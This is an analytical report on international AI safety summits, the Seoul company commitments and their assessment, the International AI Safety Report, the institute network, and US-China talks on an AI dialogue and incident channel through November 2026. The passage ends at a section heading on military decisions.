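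According to CSIS, the hosts kept the Bletchley guest list and invited China only to the ministers' meeting. The president's office named the G7 countries, Australia and Singapore as the governments it had invited to the leaders' session, which fits this account better than a decision by China to stay away. China's absence from the two leaders' texts is therefore weak evidence of what it thought of them.

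The same ten countries and the EU took part in both the Bletchley testing statement and the Seoul Declaration. The countries were the G7 members, Australia, South Korea and Singapore. The early summits therefore had an inner group that included the United States but not China, even though the series has no formal membership.

China attended the ministers' meeting on 22 May. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists it among the participants but not among the 27 countries that adopted the Ministerial Statement along with the EU. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms this and says that China engaged in the discussions on AI safety, which covered areas for collaboration before the Paris summit.

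The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists twenty governments that took part. All of them except China endorsed the Ministerial Statement, as did eight countries not on the list, including Mexico, Israel and the Netherlands.

China's refusal to join the Ministerial Statement is better evidence of its views than its absence from the leaders' texts, because its officials had joined the talks. The British and Japanese accounts contain no public explanation from either government. Only the Ministerial Statement dealt with thresholds for severe risk and outside evaluation of models, so China may have been wary of letting outsiders examine Chinese systems. It may equally have been reluctant to join a text that followed from a leaders' meeting to which it was not invited. The governments published nothing that gives a good basis for choosing between these explanations.

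Other Chinese organisations went further than their government. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the technology company Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, all took part in the summit. At least one Chinese company was also among the 16 that had made the company commitments the day before. Their involvement gives some indication of what the Chinese government would allow but little of what it would promise, because a government can let its companies and scientists take part without making commitments itself.

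### Paris: China signs and the United States refuses

In Paris the two countries swapped places. China endorsed the summit statement on 11 February 2025, and the United States did not.

The number of countries that signed alongside China depends on when one counts. The Élysée's same-day list has 58 numbered entries, but Estonia appears twice, so it names 57 countries. China Daily (2025) reported around 60, and Climate Action later gave 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. These figures are compatible, because the Élysée had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event.

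China had good reasons to support the statement. Its emphasis on access suited a government that wanted development to count as much as security. The participants also reaffirmed their commitment to a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel agreed through the UN, and named the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an occasion to follow up on their promises.

The United States did not immediately give a reason for refusing to sign the statement, according to Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill of Reuters. Britain also refused. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would only ever sign up to initiatives in its national interest. According to an AP story in Newsday (2025), the British also felt that the statement did not sufficiently address "broader questions around national security". They insisted that their decision was not about the United States.

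A government would probably deny following Washington whether or not it had. But the British objection is a reasonable description of the statement, which contained little on security, and Britain had pressed the subject at the two earlier summits. The two refusals were not a joint protest. Britain wanted the statement to include more about the dangers of AI, and nothing in the American position suggests that Washington wanted the same.

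Vice-President J.D. Vance's speech at the summit is the best guide to the American position. He argued that an open regulatory environment had encouraged American companies to experiment and to invest more than anyone else. He cited an estimate that the world would spend $700 billion on AI in 2028, probably over half of it in the United States. He therefore warned that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster.

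Vance said the future of AI would be won by building things such as power plants and chip factories, not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Washington Times (2025). Fox News (2025) reported that he invited other countries to work with American firms and hoped a "deregulatory flavor" would emerge from the conference.

Vance also said the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which they were reportedly considering. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* reports that he called this a terrible mistake for those countries as well as for his own. He wanted AI to be free of ideological bias, and promised that nobody would turn American AI into a tool for authoritarian censorship.

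Vance aimed most of this at Europe. *Vance rails against 'excessive' regulation at Paris AI summit* (Adamson and Madhani, 2025) presents the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb the risks of AI, and the EU was then starting to enforce its AI Act. The speech does less to explain why the United States refused to sign this statement, which regulated nobody. An administration with Vance's views would have disliked a few passages in the statement, such as its support for the UN's plans and its warning against market concentration. Or the administration may not have wanted to join a common position on AI a few weeks after taking office. Either explanation is consistent with the speech. Vance's objection to regulation was not a response to China's support for the statement.

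Low regulation may well have helped American companies grow, but Vance's argument doesn't show that any attention to safety would hold them back. Countries still build power plants, which need safety rules too. His objection to rules that foreign governments might apply mainly to American firms was stronger, since those firms would bear the cost without having a say in the rules.

### New Delhi: both sign

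A year later, the same American administration endorsed the declaration in New Delhi, as did China. AFP counted 86 endorsing countries in all, about 50% more than were on the Élysée's first list for Paris.

The text had become easier for the United States to accept because it supported innovation and voluntary measures, close to what Vance had asked for. China gave up nothing by agreeing, since access to AI was again the main theme.

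The softness of the New Delhi summit declaration explains the American signature better than any new enthusiasm in Washington for governing AI with other countries. The American delegation expressed its own views more clearly in the pro-business declaration it signed with India at the summit, which restated Vance's position more diplomatically.

### What the two common texts share

The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations differ greatly on danger, but as agreements they have a good deal in common.

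The Bletchley Park and New Delhi declarations were open to every government at the summit, unlike the texts from the inner group. Neither requires anyone to share test results or information about a model, and both leave each government free to choose its own rules. At Bletchley Park the participants accepted that their approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and in New Delhi they relied on voluntary measures. Both declarations also support developing countries' access to AI, which did not require the United States and China to trust each other.

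The two governments have therefore publicly agreed only where they did not have to do anything together. In the 27 months between the Bletchley Park and New Delhi summits, what they agreed on became no more specific, and it became vaguer on severe risks. This is partly because the US position changed between administrations. Under President Biden, the United States endorsed all the texts on safety, including three in Seoul that China did not. Under President Trump, it refused one text and endorsed another that hardly mentioned safety. China was more consistent, accepting the broad declarations whenever it had the chance and staying out of the more detailed work on testing.

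### What a signature tells us

The summit host prepares and circulates a draft text, and each government decides whether to accept it. Two rivals can therefore both sign without having spoken to each other. A signature shows that a government could accept the text, but it is weak evidence that the government will cooperate with the other signatories.

Governments can endorse a summit text without being present. Australia joined the Seoul leaders' declaration without attending the leaders' session, according to *Prime Minister Kishida’s Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders’ Session*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The supporters of the Paris statement include Sciences Po, a French university, and Hugging Face, an AI company, in the same numbered list as China. Endorsement is therefore a poor measure of cooperation. The texts still have some value, because a government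 that has publicly endorsed a warning finds it a little more awkward to dismiss the danger later.

A missing signature is also a poor measure of cooperation between the two countries. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, where China endorsed nothing. In 2026 they agreed on the new dialogue and incident channel, after three years in which they had rarely supported the same text.

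A meeting between American and Chinese officials on the sidelines of a summit would be better evidence of a connection, but the participant lists, press releases and news stories on the four summits record no such meeting on AI. The closest is Pandaily's report that Wu held bilateral talks at Bletchley Park with other countries, which it does not name.

Governments often publicise meetings of this kind. Japan's communications ministry reported that its representative had met a German state secretary in Seoul, and the United States and India published their declaration in New Delhi. A formal US-China meeting would probably have been reported too, unless both governments wanted to keep it quiet. An informal conversation could have gone unreported. Raimondo and Wu shared a stage in 2023, and they or their staff could easily have talked afterwards. According to the public record, however, the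 two governments sat together at the summits but held their talks on AI elsewhere.

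## What the summits produced and whether promises were kept

The summits also started work that continued after they ended. Three results have lasted long enough for outsiders to check: the safety promises AI companies made in Seoul, a scientific report on the risks of AI, and the institute network. Running a test or writing a report together takes more than endorsing a declaration, so these three results better indicate whether the summits could support a US-China channel.

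### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By the Paris summit nine months later, each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it manages severe risks from its models. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists eight undertakings.

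The most important promises concern thresholds. Under them, each company decides in advance how much risk from a model would be intolerable, checks how close its models are to that level, and explains what it will do if one reaches it. For example, a company might decide that a model able to guide a beginner through making a nerve agent would pose an intolerable risk. It could then release such a model only after adding precautions that reduced the risk to a tolerable level. The signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no precautions were good enough.

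This is much firmer than what the ministers agreed in the same week, which was that they hoped to have proposals on thresholds by the Paris summit. But the companies would set the thresholds themselves and judge whether a model had crossed them. They could also change their approach, as long as they told the public why.

The companies could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive details and share them instead with trusted bodies such as their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they are headquartered. A Chinese company would therefore share them with the Chinese government, and an American company with the US government. The commitments include no provision for the two governments to share this information with each other.

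One clause could help a US-China channel, though. The signatories agreed that their thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". If the United States and China agreed on what counts as an intolerable risk, signatories in both countries would already be committed to aligning their thresholds with that agreement.

### Who signed and who published

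Only one Chinese company, the start-up Zhipu (now Z.ai), was among the first 16. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, says that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit and that those that stayed away did not necessarily lack interest.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment found strong similarities to the Seoul text, including promises to look for severe threats by red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses). The first signatories in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* include Alibaba and Baidu. They promised to study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots and to share their findings with the public. Companies in both countries have made similar promises, but most of the Chinese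 companies made theirs to a domestic industry body.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists four companies added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. They were Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that signatories were expected to share their frameworks before the summit, so the four new signatories had a weekend to do so.

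METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, runs a tracker called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In early 2025 the tracker listed 11 published frameworks, including a draft from xAI. A later version lists a twelfth, from Nvidia. The table sorts the 20 signatories by home country.

| Home country | Published a framework | Had not published one by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI |
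| China | – | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere | – |
| France | – | Mistral AI |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), names six companies that had not published a frontier safety framework, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight. The two extra companies are probably IBM and Samsung. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Neither document is what the companies promised, so eight seems the better figure.

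The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) credited Zhipu with a published framework that it was still putting into practice. The other trackers found no such framework, and neither did the institute when it checked again in 2026, so the 2025 rating was most likely a mistake.

Chinese companies may see less need for a public framework because regulators already set many of their duties. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the reviewers thought Zhipu's grade largely reflected Chinese regulation, and they criticised the company for leaving long-term safety to government guidance. A company without a published framework may therefore still do safety work. But Zhipu had promised to publish a framework, and two years after the Seoul summit it had not done so.

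### How good the frameworks are

In one of the most detailed assessments, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored each of the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: finding risks, measuring them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A company scored 0% on a criterion its framework did not mention and 100% if the framework covered it as well as possible. One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

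The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Most companies could have done much better by copying their competitors, since a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, so these percentages do not measure how much of the Seoul promise each company kept. A company could do everything it agreed to in Seoul and still score badly compared with a nuclear operator.

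In Seoul, the companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold. But all 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Such wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a company has broken its own rules.

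SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

A harder problem is that the researchers could score only what companies wrote, not what they did. A company would score too low if it was careful but documented little, and too high if it didn't do what its document said. They give xAI as an example of poor follow-through. The company released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the usual summary of a model's tests and limits, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. Its draft framework had set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the final version omitted them. By then Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

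In its 2025 assessment, the Future of Life Institute rated xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", a rating it took from xAI's own survey answers.

A company's unflattering answers about itself are more believable than its flattering ones, because it has little reason to invent them. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The institute admits that it cannot verify company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

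### Where the commitments stand in 2026

For the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence from the institute that ran to 3 June 2026. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For safety frameworks alone, the grades ranged from a B- for Anthropic to an F for DeepSeek and Mistral. The panel did its own grading, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for this part, so the two studies are not fully independent.

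The panel's most serious finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a red line. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic, for example, rewrote its framework in February 2026 and turned several firm commitments into recommendations for the whole industry.

The companies defend this by arguing that if only the most careful developer stops, its less careful rivals will carry on and the world may be no safer. That was just as true in May 2024, and the signatories made no exception for it. They allowed themselves to change how they would meet the commitments, but reading this as permission to attach a new condition to the most important one is a stretch.

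Anthropic and OpenAI have since said they support having the option to slow down or pause frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, they would do so only if several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under identical terms that others could verify. Each company could keep the promise it made in Seoul on its own, but that promise now depends on an agreement that companies cannot make without their governments.

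Some of the Seoul promises have become law. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories must give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Seoul summit contributed by spreading the practice to more companies, but Anthropic had published its first such policy in 2023, before the summits began.

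At the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI more recently signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that introduces outside audits and oversight by company boards, according to 유 (2026), in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*. All six American companies had already agreed to the Seoul commitments. The new commitment is also voluntary, but outside audits would at least reduce reliance on companies' own accounts. No Chinese company took part.

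The Seoul commitments have not brought American and Chinese developers into regular contact. The signatories promised to "work toward information sharing", and some now share it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the members that agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The forum reported in February 2026 that members had done so, but it did not name the companies or the kinds of incident. The Future of Life Institute found no such arrangement for the Chinese companies it assessed.

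Judging the companies brought experts from the two countries closer together than the commitments did. The institute's panel included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, but they took part as individuals, at the invitation of a private organisation.

### The scientific report

The International AI Safety Report has been more of a shared effort than the company commitments. The countries at Bletchley Park mandated it. The British government commissioned the 2026 edition and provides the secretariat within its AI Security Institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

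The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), was published in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of its advisory panel, but the more than 100 experts who contributed had full discretion over the content. This makes it easier for rival governments to take part, because they don't have to negotiate every sentence or accept responsibility for it.

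China backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, along with Britain and the EU. The United States had supported the previous edition but declined to back this one, as Bengio confirmed. Later that month the same administration endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk".

Backing the report would not have obliged the United States to do anything, so its refusal looks more like reluctance to be associated with the report's subject than worry about new duties. The refusal also weakens any claim that the report could serve as a channel for official US-China cooperation. American scientists can still contribute as independent experts, but their government no longer backs the report.

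The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on what AI can do, what risks it creates and how well precautions work. It found that the evidence for several risks had grown substantially, and that risk management was improving but still insufficient. The report is itself meant to be an example of international coordination, with countries working together on problems they share. It also helps governments keep track of the Seoul promises, since its sources include SaferAI's assessment of company frameworks and METR's comparison of them.

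A shared assessment of the evidence could give any two governments discussing AI a common vocabulary and spare them some arguments about basic facts. But experts need months to write a report like this, and they rely heavily on research that is already public. The report would not help anyone alert Beijing within a day if an American laboratory lost control of a model.

### The institute network

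The institute network, by contrast, includes the United States but not China. Its ten founding members launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In their mission statement, they wrote that they were building on the Statement of Intent that leaders had agreed in Seoul (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

The network's founders were evidently willing to admit a country that had not signed the Statement of Intent. Kenya was a founding member, though it is not among the signatories listed in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China had not signed either, but this alone does not explain its absence from the network.

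The institutes have exchanged methods for evaluating AI and run joint tests, in which several institutes usually give the same model the same tasks and compare their results. These comparisons matter because small differences in how testers phrase a question or score an answer can change the outcome. Institutes that have worked through such differences have a better idea of how far to trust one another's findings.

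American and Chinese testers have gained no such experience through the network. If one side announced that a model could help with a biological weapon and the other disagreed, they would have to work out, perhaps during a crisis, whether the two teams had seen different behaviour or had just measured it differently.

The network has also changed its stated purpose. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted that the new name omits ‘safety’. At the launch a year earlier, the members had described themselves as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. The UK government now stressed the science of measurement, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the network's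 mission was to make trust the foundation of progress.

The new name fits the shift from danger to trust and adoption in the later summit texts. It may also have been practical, since the American administration disliked the language of AI safety and the United States was still a member. The work seems to have changed less than the name. The members have since met in Seoul to continue drafting best practice for evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Chinese scientists can read the guidance the network publishes, but they are not part of the discussions behind it and cannot see any results the members keep private.

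### China's counterpart

Chinese membership was hard to arrange at first because it was unclear whom the network could invite. In November 2024, as the institutes gathered in San Francisco, Elmgren and Guest asked in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* what China's equivalent was.

Three months later, the China AI Safety and Development Association launched during the Paris summit in February 2025. Its founders include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, according to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted the association as an attempt to gain a place in international discussions after China had been left out of the network.

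Observers disagree about how much of an institute it is. A later Carnegie Endowment study (2025) calls it China's "self-described counterpart" to the foreign institutes and describes it as a sign that China is talking more concretely about catastrophic risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also counts China among the few places with a dedicated safety institute. But Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes a loose network with no secretariat or executive body, and suggests that the Chinese government had not yet decided what it wanted.

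The association's name gives the sceptics some support. In Chinese, it is a "research network" for AI development and safety, in that order. Only the English name uses "association" and puts safety first. Foreign institutes looking for a partner also have another candidate, the separate Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which is headed by Yi Zeng and also uses the abbreviation AISI.

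These details matter more for testing than for conversation. A loose network can send good scientists to a conference, but exchanging sensitive test results requires someone to receive them, keep them secret and answer for any leak. It is hard to see who would do that in a body without a secretariat.

The association's known contacts with foreigners have so far been conversations. On 11 February 2025, it hosted an official side event at the Paris summit, where Chinese and foreign experts discussed progress in AI technology and its uses, according to *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer attracted more foreign visitors than in earlier years and gave the association another chance to meet its counterparts.

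Ten months after the Paris launch, the network still had the same ten members, even though there was now a Chinese body to invite. The members may have doubted that the association could speak for the Chinese state, or they may have worried about sensitive results, which also seems to be why China was kept out of the testing agreement at Bletchley Park.

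## What Washington and Beijing have agreed between themselves

The American and Chinese governments have dealt with each other on AI mainly through their presidents and trade officials. Between November 2023 and early December 2026, they held one formal round of talks, took a common position on nuclear weapons, and agreed to set up the AI dialogue and the incident channel. The US treasury secretary has also described an agreement on military AI, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not include it.

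In 2026 the two governments published separate accounts of their meetings, known as readouts. The best evidence that they agreed on a point is that it appears in both readouts. A point in only one is weaker evidence, because each government chooses what to include, and a remark in a television interview is weaker still.

### One round of talks in Geneva

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Park summit, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but never held a second round. The talks had depended on an understanding between Biden and Xi, but Biden's departure in January 2025 cannot fully explain why there was no second round, because his administration had eight months after Geneva to arrange one. The mismatch that Brookings saw between the two delegations may have left them with little to follow up.

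Biden and Xi were more definite in November 2024, when they agreed that the use of nuclear weapons must remain a human decision, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The agreement covers one kind of decision, which only a few top leaders in each state can make, and both governments can keep to it without further meetings. That may be why the presidents could agree on it when the wider talks had stalled.

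The promise is also hard to check. A president could give the order himself and still rely on a warning that an AI system had produced from radar and satellite data. The other government could not know how much his advisers had questioned that warning.

### How the talks resumed

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to make a fresh start on AI. On 24 July, after reports that Trump expected the leaders to discuss AI, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was ready to work with the United States to carry out the presidents' "important consensus" on the subject, according to The Beijing News' *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识* (2026).

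Economic negotiators then took up the work. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is almost entirely about trade, with one sentence on AI at the end. AI seems to have mattered more to the Americans. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that at these meetings Bessent focused on creating the incident channel.

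Xi's state visit to the United States followed on 23–25 September. According to the Chinese readout of the White House talks, reported by Xinhua in *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries competed in AI but had even more room to cooperate. He wanted each to use its strengths instead of guarding against the other, which was probably a complaint about American limits on chip sales. He also called for joint work against AI misuse and for humans to keep control of the technology.

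In the same readout, Trump says that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking about it and cooperate more. This makes him seem closer to Xi than he does in his public remarks, but Chinese officials chose which of his words to publish. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* describes Trump as having repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think a technology is important without fearing it.

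### Two texts for one agreement

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. Beijing did not comment immediately but released its own list of results the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the full Chinese list, in which AI is the seventh item. The American wording in the table comes from CNA and Berkowitz.

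| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" |
| Timing | Next meeting by November | "The next exchange will occur in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "Bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "Bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
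| Word for the technology | Both sides agreed to use "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

The two texts are so similar that the governments almost certainly worked from a common draft. Each must therefore have known that the other would use a different name.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese list contains no such agreement. On 19 November the official Chinese account of their latest meeting again used "artificial intelligence", though Trump repeated the next day that Xi liked the new term. Xi may have been polite about it in conversation, but his government has not adopted it.

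The difference in name could matter. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human, and in that sense "SI incident" would exclude most accidents involving today's models. The Trump administration uses the word for AI in general, so for now the two names probably cover the same things. A later administration might use it differently, and a written definition would then help. Neither government has published one, and Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify.

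The two phrases about timing are easier to reconcile. Both governments probably had the same plan in mind, and an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), describes an AI dialogue scheduled for November. Taken literally, though, the phrases allow different dates. A meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one, and if "by November" meant before the month began, a meeting in late November would have met only the Chinese one.

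The word "next" is more puzzling, because it implies that the two sides had already met for the dialogue they were just establishing. They might have been counting the Geneva round of 2024. Xi also seemed to have earlier contact in mind on 24 September, when he said the two sides could "continue to engage in dialogue on AI", according to the English version of his remarks in Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026).

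The New York talks of 20 September are more likely to have been the first exchange. They had taken place only a few days earlier, and Xinhua had already called their AI part "dialogues". Bessent later described the arrangement as a "new dialogue", which also suggests that he was not continuing the Biden administration's talks. If the New York talks did count, then a conversation about AI at the end of a trade negotiation is enough to qualify as an exchange, and the two governments could easily keep their promise to hold another in November.

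The Chinese list also includes a promise to support each other's hosting of the APEC and G20 summits, but it does not mention the AI summits. It names no ministry for the dialogue or the incident channel, and sets no date for the channel to be working. According to a further paragraph, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". That arrangement is separate from the incident channel, so it is unclear which one an officer should use if a military AI system goes wrong.

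### What Bessent added

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

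His most important addition was the plan to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. In September the two sides had promised only to exchange views on risks and benefits, which officials can do without knowing much about any particular model. To compare tests, they would need technical staff who could explain what the tests measured and left out. China had stayed out of the summits' work on testing, so agreeing to this would be a real change. But Bessent said he "expected" the exchange, and China's September and November readouts do not mention it.

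He also still described the arrangements as unfinished. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as saying that the two countries had "begun that important work by establishing a new dialogue". He said they had agreed to set up the channel, but did not claim that it was open. The Shenzhen meeting the following week was supposed to move the dialogue forward.

### Who is in charge of the talks

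Neither government has named a head of delegation for the dialogue or an office to staff the channel. Bessent has been the most visible American official. He worked on the channel in New York, explained the dialogue in November and described the results of the Shenzhen meeting. He Lifeng led the New York talks for China and attended the presidents' meetings in Washington and Shenzhen.

Trade officials are a good choice for this work because they meet often, already know one another, and can get a decision from their presidents quickly. The Geneva talks of 2024 had no such team to keep them going. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable.

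But trade officials do not test AI models, so the dialogue would need technical officials to cover what Bessent described. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists the finance minister, the foreign minister and the head of the state planning commission among the officials who joined Xi in Shenzhen. The science ministry and the internet regulator, which both took part in Geneva in 2024, are not on the list. Technical officials may still join the dialogue, since a president's delegation is not a team of negotiators.

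### The strain from chip controls

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States already limited the sale of such chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them in foreign data centres and train models over the internet. The new rules were meant to prevent this.

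China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, Beijing could let its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire later that month, and could also tighten its controls on rare earths again. These materials are used in products including electronics and weapons.

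The same article reports that Bessent's department helped draft the latest American restrictions. Bessent has therefore been promoting an exchange on AI safety while working to limit the computing power available to Chinese developers. The Commerce Department similarly both issues the chip rules and houses the American AI testers.

Washington says the two policies do not conflict. Bessent argued that a promise to keep humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks, and that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against such models.

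Bessent's argument is convincing for military decisions, because a government has its own reasons to keep control of its weapons, whatever it thinks of the other side's trade policy. It is weaker for exchanges on testing. If Chinese officials explain how they test their best models, they may reveal how capable those models are and how much computing power they required. Washington could use this information to decide which chips to restrict next, so Chinese officials would have reason to say as little as possible.

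The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new rules. Xi gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, though perhaps only because he hoped to prevent further restrictions. The Natixis economist Alicia Garcia Herrero thought Beijing had good reason to preserve its relationship with Trump, because divisions within his administration were driving the latest controls. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, describes one such division, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling American chips to China while Bessent took a harder line. Trump said after the trip that he wanted China to have only "older chips" and could accept selling it none.

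### What was said in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records one new agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. On AI, Xi says the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

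This is Xi's recommendation, and Xinhua does not report Trump's answer. Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times that both sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, which is a little stronger than Xinhua's English text. The readout does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, although the presidents had agreed on both less than two months earlier.

The United States had not published its own account of what the presidents agreed when Bloomberg's story appeared. The American version comes from what Trump and Bessent told journalists.

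| What they said about AI | Who said it | In the Chinese readout? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Bessent, 20 November | Only a general call for human control |
| It would be good to have at least some minimum limits | Trump, 19 November | No |
| The two presidents will create "joint guardrails" | Trump, 20 November | No |

### Human involvement in military decisions

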